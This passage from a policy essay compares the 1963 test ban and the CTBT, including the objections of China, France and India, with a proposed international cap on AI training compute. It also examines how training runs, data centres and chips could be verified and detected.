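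The superpowers' response to China's first test is better evidence that it mattered how little they had given up. Shortly before the Moscow talks, Kennedy told Macmillan that the United States would have to resume testing once China had tested, and his negotiators wanted a withdrawal clause to allow this. China exploded its bomb in October 1964, and neither superpower withdrew. By then both could test underground as often as they wanted, so they had little to gain by leaving, and returning to atmospheric tests would have revived the protests.

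## The refusals of China, France and India

China rejected the 1963 treaty five days before the superpowers and Britain signed it in Moscow. France refused it too. India signed, but in 1996 it turned down the complete ban that its prime minister had called for in 1954. All three complained that a test ban favours countries that have already done their testing. The complaint had some basis, since the superpowers had wanted a ban partly because it would favour them. Countries behind in AI could make the same complaint about a cap on training runs.

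### China's counterproposal

On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government called on every country to give up nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones along with the means of delivering them, and close all the institutions that researched, tested or made them. The Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* lists four first steps. Countries would close their military bases abroad and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept there. They would also set up nuclear-free zones in several regions, stop trading in nuclear weapons and the data needed to make them, and end all tests, including underground ones. Two days later Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to all heads of government proposing a world summit on the plan.

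One of the nuclear-free zones China proposed would have covered Asia and the Pacific, including China, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Taken literally, this first step would have disarmed both superpowers and stopped China from building a bomb, but China could be confident that nobody would accept the offer.

China's ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, explained the refusal to his American counterpart, John Cabot, on 7 August. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports Wang's view that the treaty let the United States go on making weapons and testing underground while "binding hands of peace-loving countries". He listed American nuclear forces around China, including those on Guam, in Korea and Taiwan, and on ships in the Pacific. He also said that people wanted to prevent nuclear war rather than the spread of nuclear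 weapons. Cabot replied that complete disarmament was impossible without verification, which was a good answer to the Chinese counterproposal but not to Wang's complaint about the treaty.

China also had a grievance against the Soviet Union. It said that Moscow had promised in October 1957 to help with defence technology, then torn up the agreement in June 1959 and refused to supply a sample atomic bomb. Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, doubts some details of this account but notes that the Soviet government admitted refusing to hand over bombs. The Chinese also accused Khrushchev of having "divorced the cessation of nuclear tests from the question of disarmament" in 1956. Treating tests separately eventually made a treaty possible, but for a country without the bomb, it removed the part of the bargain that would have reduced other countries' arsenals.

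After its first test in October 1964, the Chinese government said in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) that it was developing nuclear weapons "under compulsion" because of American threats. It also promised never to use them first.

### De Gaulle's reasons

In April 1961, during the superpowers' testing moratorium, President Charles de Gaulle had argued that they no longer needed tests because they could already destroy the whole world. France had carried out three tests, and he put the others' total at 120 or more. The real figure was over twice that. In CVCE's transcript, *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle* (1961), he complains that the outcry over tests was "against France, and France alone", although people had been protesting against American and Soviet tests for years.

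That July his foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), told the French ambassador in Washington that France could not consider stopping tests unless the nuclear powers converted existing stocks to peaceful uses. De Gaulle took the same position when he refused the treaty on 29 July 1963. According to Time's *Cold War*, he said the treaty "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us".

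The fullest statement of the French case is a circular to embassies that October, the French Foreign Ministry's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963). It points out that the treaty did not destroy, limit or control any weapons, and that the Americans admitted to having tens of thousands of warheads. The ministry thought the treaty's most obvious effect would be to "crystallise" the American and Soviet arsenals at their current level, yet it also complained that both countries could still improve and enlarge them. These claims are consistent only if "crystallise" refers to the ranking, with the superpowers staying ahead and everyone else finding it harder to catch up.

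France had proposed in 1959 to start by eliminating missiles and aircraft, because the stocks of warheads had grown too large to track. This was more practical than the Chinese plan, and the superpowers did later limit missiles and launchers before warheads. But the French also wanted substantial amounts of fissile material converted to peaceful uses, which the superpowers were no more likely to accept from France than from each other.

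Despite what de Gaulle said, the treaty would have inconvenienced France. French tests in the Sahara were by then underground, so the treaty would have allowed them. But France expected to lose the Sahara under its independence agreement with Algeria, and was preparing a new site in Polynesia, where it later carried out atmospheric tests, which the treaty banned. The ministry argued that the superpowers had tested so much that they could give up atmospheric tests without endangering their security, whereas France could not. It also said that France had every reason to be careful because 30,000 French nationals lived in Polynesia. But the United States had governed the Marshall Islands, and its tests there still exposed the people of Rongelap to fallout.

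Some American officials hoped to trade technology for French agreement. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* (1963), George Ball, the under secretary of state, summarised their argument that de Gaulle would sign only if the United States gave him the technology he would otherwise get from testing. Kennedy hinted at such an offer in public. Time reported that de Gaulle did not want to owe the United States anything, least of all for nuclear knowledge. A trade like this might work for a government that mainly wants the results of a test, but de Gaulle wanted weapons that did not depend on another country's goodwill.

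### Nehru's standstill

India's first proposal asked for much less than China or France later did. On 2 April 1954, a month after the Bravo test, Nehru told parliament that the nuclear powers should agree on a "standstill" in explosions, even if ending production and stockpiling had to wait. He also wanted them to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects, and urged countries without the bomb to add to the pressure on them. India sent the proposal to the UN and said it would leave the disputes over inspection and stockpiles open.

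The *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) includes Nehru's standstill proposal as an annex. The UN commission had already assigned the detailed talks to a subcommittee of Canada, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. It had voted 10 to 1 against a Soviet request to add China, Czechoslovakia and India, so India had no seat in the talks where governments might have negotiated its proposal. Nearly a year later, a British member of parliament asked whether the government would support the standstill. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that the question did not yet arise (Hansard, 1955).

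India signed the 1963 treaty, but the superpowers' underground tests soon disappointed it and other non-aligned countries. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964. In 1968 governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised the five countries that had tested before 1967 as nuclear powers and required every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. China and France therefore gained legal status as nuclear powers despite having refused the 1963 treaty, while India, which had signed it, did not. India rejected the 1968 treaty as discriminatory.

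In 1974 India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, which the 1963 treaty allowed because it was underground. India did not test again for more than two decades, but its foreign minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, said in July 1996 that it was keeping its nuclear option open, according to the records of the Lok Sabha (1996), the lower house of parliament.

### India's objections to the CTBT

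India took part in the CTBT negotiations from their start in January 1994. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, said that India could not accept the emerging treaty (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting*, 1996).

Ghose objected that the draft did not commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons by any date. Its preamble mentioned disarmament, but she said the nuclear powers had ignored similar non-binding promises in other treaties. A year earlier, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely. India thought the extension permanently legitimised the five powers' arsenals, and saw the CTBT as another permanent treaty of the same kind.

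She also objected that the draft would ban only explosions, which made it a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty". The nuclear powers could keep refining their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would cover these methods too.

A ban on explosions alone would have affected countries unequally, because simulations are more useful to a country with many real tests to check them against. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests, China 45 and India one.

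India also refused for reasons of national security. Ghose said that countries around India were continuing their weapons programmes, openly or in secret, and that India would accept no restraint on its capability while others refused to give up their weapons. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty just to keep its nuclear option. Gujral had said openly that India was keeping the option, so Ledogar was at least partly right. *India and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also argues that security and survival, more than principle, explain why India turned against the idea it had proposed.

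India's objections may nonetheless have been sincere. In late August its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said that it was still prepared to negotiate a ban tied to a disarmament timetable (United Nations, 1996), but the nuclear powers were never likely to take up the offer and find out whether India meant it.

Ghose said of the draft, "This was not the CTBT that India envisaged in 1954." But Nehru had also proposed stopping explosions first and leaving production and stockpiles for later. A stronger argument for her position is that Nehru wanted a standstill while governments worked towards eliminating the weapons, and 42 years later they had not agreed to do so.

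India's demands would have made the treaty fairer but much harder to verify, because inspectors would have had to look for hidden warheads and judge laboratory work. Negotiators had made progress on testing largely by leaving these problems out.

### The last French and Chinese tests

The non-aligned countries wanted to finish the CTBT before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of spring 1995. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that France and China helped prevent this. China wanted to keep testing, and France wanted to leave the choice to the president it would elect that May.

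France then tested again in the Pacific. It announced that this series would be its last and accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions, including the very small ones that the American, British and Russian militaries wanted to continue, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced China's test of 8 June 1996 and also supported a complete ban. China tested once more on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day. Its government said that more than thirty years of work had given it an effective nuclear force for self-defence, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*.

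When the CTBT reached the UN that September, the Chinese delegate, Sha Zukang, said that China was "not entirely satisfied" with it. He regretted that it did not mention a future ban on nuclear weapons or a promise not to use them first. China supported it anyway. In 1963 China had rejected a much weaker test ban, partly because it did not lead to complete disarmament. The CTBT did not either, but by 1996 China had carried out the tests it needed, so a ban would limit its weapons program much less. The change suggests that China's need to test had mattered more to it than the principle of complete disarmament.

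The delegate of the Marshall Islands, speaking for the South Pacific states, told the same meeting that the nuclear powers' agreement to stop testing had come at the expense of Pacific peoples (UN General Assembly, *123rd plenary meeting*, 1996).

### Replies to the discrimination argument

Supporters of the CTBT replied that it would restrain the nuclear powers too. Slovakia's ambassador said in Geneva that it would curb improvements to existing weapons and the development of new types. The Acronym Institute records a similar argument, that a ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions would prevent the development of new kinds of weapon. This is a fair reply to the claim that the treaty did not constrain the leading nuclear powers, since computers are better at maintaining a tested design than at showing that a very different one would work. But it does not show that the burden was equal,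 because a ban could slow Indian designers more than American ones.

A country without tested weapons also gains if its neighbours cannot test. India worried about Pakistan, which had never carried out a nuclear test and would have had to accept the same ban. Malaysia's delegate warned the countries staying out that they might start a nuclear arms race between themselves. The argument is weaker for China, India's other rival, because China would have kept what it had learned from its tests, while India would have had to stop after one.

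Most countries without nuclear weapons supported the treaty. It had 126 sponsors at the UN, and the General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India against it. Shah answered that almost every non-aligned country in the debate had raised India's two objections, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). Malaysia's delegate raised both, calling the text "essentially flawed" and criticising the missing timetable and the freedom to test in laboratories. But he voted for the treaty, and said that Malaysia could not support countries that used the treaty's imperfections as an excuse to pursue nuclear weapons. Egypt also backed it as a limited step, while complaining that it lacked a commitment to disarmament.

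These votes show that many governments preferred an unequal ban to none. They are weaker evidence that the ban was fair to India, because a country with no plans to build a bomb gave up almost nothing by supporting it.

### A veto for 44 countries

The CTBT can take effect only after 44 listed countries ratify it. These countries took part in the 1996 negotiations as members of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. Reactors were a rough sign of who might be able to build a bomb, and the list includes all five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. France had argued that every country with a military nuclear capability needed to join. Otherwise, the five might have given up testing while others were free to continue.

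India saw this rule as an attempt to force it to join the treaty. Gujral complained in the Lok Sabha's *Statement re* (1996) that the rule appeared on 28 June, two days after India had withdrawn its stations from the planned monitoring network. In August India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which required consensus. Australia then took an identical text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted the treaty, but India could still keep it from taking effect.

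Malaysia's delegate saw the problem before the vote. He called the rule "a major, perhaps fatal flaw" because any unhappy country on the list could use it as a veto, and wondered whether some governments wanted the treaty never to take effect. Even with very willing governments, the requirement would have been demanding. If each of the 44 had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would do so is

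0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percent. In reality their decisions affect one another, and Pakistan was also openly refusing to sign by September 1996, according to IPS.

The treaty provides for a conference if it has not taken effect after three years, but the conference can only encourage countries to ratify, not remove any from the list of those that must. A country that has signed can still block the treaty by not ratifying it, and signatories now account for six of the nine missing ratifications. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It took effect about two months after they signed it, even though China and France had not joined.

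### What refusal cost

The refusals hurt China and France mainly in reputation. In August 1963 only Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam had formally joined China in refusing to sign. France was the only Western country to refuse, and Time reported that West Germany's decision to sign especially galled de Gaulle. Both countries tested in the atmosphere anyway, France until 1974 and China until 1980, and then moved underground. Fiji's delegate said in 1996 that protests against testing in the South Pacific had led to the region's nuclear-free zone, but France kept testing there for years after the zone was created.

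India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed the same month. The United States and Japan imposed economic sanctions on both, although the United States lifted most of its own within a few years. India had kept its freedom to test, but its neighbour Pakistan had now openly shown that it could build the bomb.

The bans therefore made testing more politically damaging but did not stop any of these three governments. It is harder to know how many other countries the bans discouraged, since governments that gave up nuclear weapons work usually had several reasons. India announced a moratorium after its 1998 tests and has kept it, though it still has not signed the CTBT.

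## A proposed cap on AI training compute

The success of a cap on AI training depends largely on whether training is a chokepoint, a step that every developer must take and that others can observe or block.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would cap AI training compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI much smarter than people would wipe out humanity if companies built it with today's methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until developers could make it safe. That is far more ambitious than the 1963 test ban treaty, whose parties went on improving their weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposal.

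### What the draft would limit

The draft measures a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. It would ban every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. An international technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

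A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Nobody could recall those copies, so the draft would let people keep using the models but not improve them much.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place or network to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

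Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is easier to define and measure. They cite the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical cap, and describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

### The cap and the runs of 2026

The time a cluster needs for a run is

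time = FLOP / (number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency).

On paper, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume an efficiency of 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10²² FLOP in

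10²² / (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 632,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chips run at half the speed and would need about 15 days.

Leading companies train on a very different scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a higher New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

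The table shows how long two clusters would take to reach each limit and to complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The larger cluster has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, which is Epoch AI's figure for the largest known AI data centre. The table assumes that the whole cluster is used for a single run at the same efficiency.

| Training compute | What it corresponds to | 16 H100s | 700,000 H100s |
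|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above this need permission | 7.3 days | 14 seconds |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ceiling on further training of existing models | 73 days | 2.4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling on all runs | 2 years | 24 minutes |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Roughly the GPT-6 Astra run | 2,000 years | 17 days |

The proposed cap is about a thousandth of the compute used for the GPT-6 Astra run. Scher and colleagues chose it in 2025 because it was slightly below what some efficient, near-frontier models had used, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and to leave a margin for better methods. This cap would end frontier training, whereas the 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974 let the superpowers run most of the tests they wanted. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be closer to the 1974 limit, and probably as easy for the leading companies to accept as that limit was for the superpowers.

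Scher and colleagues argue that no one would bother using an unregistered cluster to break the main ban, because it would take two years. But the same cluster could pass the ceiling for existing models in about ten weeks, so enforcing that ceiling would depend heavily on informants and intelligence.

A government that openly broke the agreement could move much faster, since a large data centre could pass the main ceiling in less than half an hour. Destroying the chips would prevent this, and rebuilding the industry might then take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, one month more than the 1963 treaty did. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so the notice would give the parties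 time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. It would help less against a party that already had the chips and ignored the notice period.

### How a training run differs from a test

After a successful nuclear test, a state still has to manufacture each warhead and find the plutonium or uranium for it. A training run produces the finished model, whose weights are a file that the developer can copy to as many chips as it has. In this respect, training is more like producing fissile material, which governments never agreed to stop, than like testing. Model weights are also easier to multiply than plutonium, because copying them uses nothing up.

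Training partly resembles testing, because developers find out what a large model can do only once they have trained it. Smaller trial runs are probably the closest equivalent of a nuclear test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones, so developers need bigger trials to find the ideas that work at large scale. A cap would therefore hinder both running these trials and training the final model.

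Missing one violation of the cap could be more serious than missing one nuclear test, because a training run produces the finished model. A state that secretly tested a small device would still have to turn what it learned into weapons while others watched, whereas a state that secretly trained a powerful model could start using it at once. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". But a run slightly above their cap would not produce superintelligence, since companies have already done runs hundreds of times larger without producing it. The dangerous violations would be much larger runs or runs that used much better methods.

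A training cap would leave existing models in use, just as the fissile cutoff would have left the United States old stocks to turn into new weapons. These models can also do new kinds of work, including AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more intrusive monitoring. They therefore want a halt before anyone trains such a model.

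The draft treaty would also require an inventory of chips, whereas a test ban requires no inventory. An error of 2.5 percent, like the one in the American plutonium accounts, would leave the equivalent of 17,500 H100s unaccounted for at the largest known AI data centre alone. A violator would have to bring many of these chips together to train a frontier model, which would make them easier to find.

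### Getting more from less compute

A limit on compute restrains AI only as long as developers need a lot of compute to make a capable model. Better algorithms are steadily reducing the amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after *n* years a run at the cap would be worth

10²⁴ × 3ⁿ FLOP

of today's training. It would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years.

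Progress may have become faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest part of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times faster. Larger runs also reduce the loss, so the acceleration doesn't show by itself that algorithms are improving faster. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

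Developers can also improve a model after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect these gains. In the figures summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o1.

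Reinforcement learning counts as training under the draft, so developers could not use it to get around the cap. But the comparison suggests that the size of a pretraining run is a poor guide to how capable the final model will be. This makes the ceiling on further training of existing models more important, and an unregistered cluster could exceed that ceiling in ten weeks.

Some of o1's advantage comes from inference, because it works through a problem at length before answering. This takes more computation for each answer but does not change the model's weights, so it does not count towards a training cap. Scher and colleagues describe models like o1 as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on very large training runs. Their draft would put the larger clusters under inspection but still allow inference on existing models.

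Another way to save compute is to train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model benefits from the stronger one's training, but only the new run would count toward a cap. Scher suggests an agreement could limit how much AI-generated text developers train on, or which models may produce it. Inspectors would then need to verify the training data, and the methods for doing that are not ready.

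Finke concludes that even a cap below the amount of compute developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had a similar weakness, since weapons designers kept making progress through underground tests. Governments could have closed that gap by banning underground tests too, but no single further ban would stop all the ways of getting more from the same compute.

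### Why frontier developers still need scarce chips

Some of the improvement in algorithms may depend on large amounts of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined estimates that algorithms had made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years. Most of the innovations it tested brought small gains, less than tenfold in total. Much larger gains came from two changes that help more as runs get bigger: the move to the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

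If that holds for future innovations, a developer confined to 10²⁴ FLOP would improve more slowly than the threefold yearly average suggests. A cap would also prevent developers from discovering which methods work best at larger scales. But the study compared pretraining at compute levels up to those of 2023, so it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning or the methods behind the recent acceleration.

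The largest developers have kept using more compute even as algorithms have improved. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed, would take about 3,200 H100s running for a full year. That is 200 times as many chips as the draft would leave unregistered.

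These chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Although China is developing its own supply chain, Scher and colleagues think that monitoring the production of new chips is quite feasible.

Existing chips would be harder to track because they have many owners. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

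A large training run is still a chokepoint for anyone who wants to build the most capable model of the day. It is a weaker chokepoint for someone who wants to match an existing model, and it gets weaker every year. Simulations also made nuclear testing less important, but only for countries that had data from earlier tests, whereas newcomers to AI can often start from published methods and weights.

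### Limiting something other than compute

AI companies have proposed measures that might track capability more closely than compute does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that other methods mainly put it to use. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to exceed a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on loss would at least account for better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on compute does not.

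Losses are hard to compare between companies. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to a shared limit than they are. American officials made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when they estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula suited to the rock in Nevada.

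Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent. This limit would cover small experiments as well as large runs, but it would not stop the company's total compute from growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's total capacity grew that fast, it would be using as much compute for capabilities research as before the limit in about 16 months.

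Auditors would also have to decide what each job on a company's chips was for. Dean and Larsen think that the companies' own logs would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6 percent.

### Why the draft also limits research

Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable or help people evade the agreement. They say such bans are normally a bad idea, but think a cap on compute would soon fail without one. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the registration limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter.

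Steady progress would give governments some warning, but a single discovery can bring a sudden jump. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach that needs far fewer chips than current methods, and a cap on training compute would then restrain very little.

Registering chips would do little to stop such research. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have worked out around half of the innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s. Trying the ideas at full scale takes far more chips, so inspectors at registered data centres could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. This would make it harder for a secret project to use its discoveries at that scale, unless it also had a large secret data centre.

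As under the Baruch Plan, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from similar work that is allowed. Restricting AI research may be somewhat easier in one respect, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher informally estimates that making the research a crime would reduce effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That reduction depends on governments enforcing the law, including against their own projects.

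In a paper published in June 2026, Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance but is uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban. Scher recommends whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering as the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could use both right away, whereas most methods of checking what chips are doing need more development. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

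In Scher's view, secret data centres are the hardest problem, and it will get harder as AI systems take over more of the research. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, and experts can talk to inspectors or journalists. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

Scher favours automated reviews of code and of what AI models are doing for companies that declare their work. These reviews could report violations without showing inspectors trade secrets. Like the American system for comparing warheads, they could check only what inspectors were shown, and would miss any data centre the inspectors did not know about.

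## What outsiders can see of a large AI training run

A legal limit on training is useful only if other governments can tell when somebody exceeds it. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, explored this in August 2026 with a deliberately demanding example. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and to let a joint body monitor each one. Both can keep building better models, but each gets some warning of what the other is doing. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, though a cap would need much the same monitoring.

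In Daley's example, laboratories and data centre operators keep records that are hard to falsify. The joint body compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy. This requires cooperation, but governments can also learn a lot without it.

### Buildings, cooling and power

The largest AI data centres are hard to miss. In November 2026 the biggest one Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Its computing equipment had the capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips and drew 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Together, the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list could draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

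The largest of these sites had 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and about 690,000 in March 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that this record has doubled every seven months. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If both trends continue, the electricity needed for a given amount of computing will halve about every two years, which will make a training run of a fixed size harder to notice.

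Epoch AI (2025) put the usual cost of such a site at $29 billion per gigawatt. Building one typically takes between just over one year and 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The fastest plan Finke found for a gigawatt site would take 12 months, so outsiders have plenty of time to notice construction.

A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of what outsiders can learn about China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025, because it was structurally complete and coloured smears in a satellite image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. The following March, water vapour was visible above some of the cooling towers. In May, Epoch counted a second building as running, partly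 because cars were parked outside. By August, it estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. On these figures, Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity, which makes a Chinese site of a given capacity easier to spot.

The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That is a little better than seismologists' estimates of the yield of North Korea's 2017 test. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, though clouds can obscure them, and that sharp images are much rarer.

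Power equipment is visible too, though counts sometimes differ. In April 2026 campaigners sued over what they believed were 33 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that supply SpaceXAI's data centres. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some turbines may have arrived between the counts.

### Smaller sites and missing chips

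Companies usually announce their largest data centres, so finding those is a fairly easy test of detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can reliably find the site. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

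The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Outsiders' ability to detect the training runs an agreement covers depends on how large those runs are. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At the 50 percent efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that finishes in 90 days needs about 130,000 H100s and 170 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period needs 13,000 H100s and 17 megawatts, which is still enough for satellites to find the site. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty, needs only 130 H100s and less than 0.2 megawatts.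 Outsiders could probably find the sites that today's frontier runs need, but they would have little chance of finding the site of a run only slightly above the treaty's ceiling.

Chip sales are another source. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That is twice the share missing from the American plutonium accounts.

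If those million chips were H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, but they would need 1.3 gigawatts, which would make the site one of the largest in the world. The missing chips are more worrying if they are spread over many sites that work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, both for this reason and because very few companies make the chips. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

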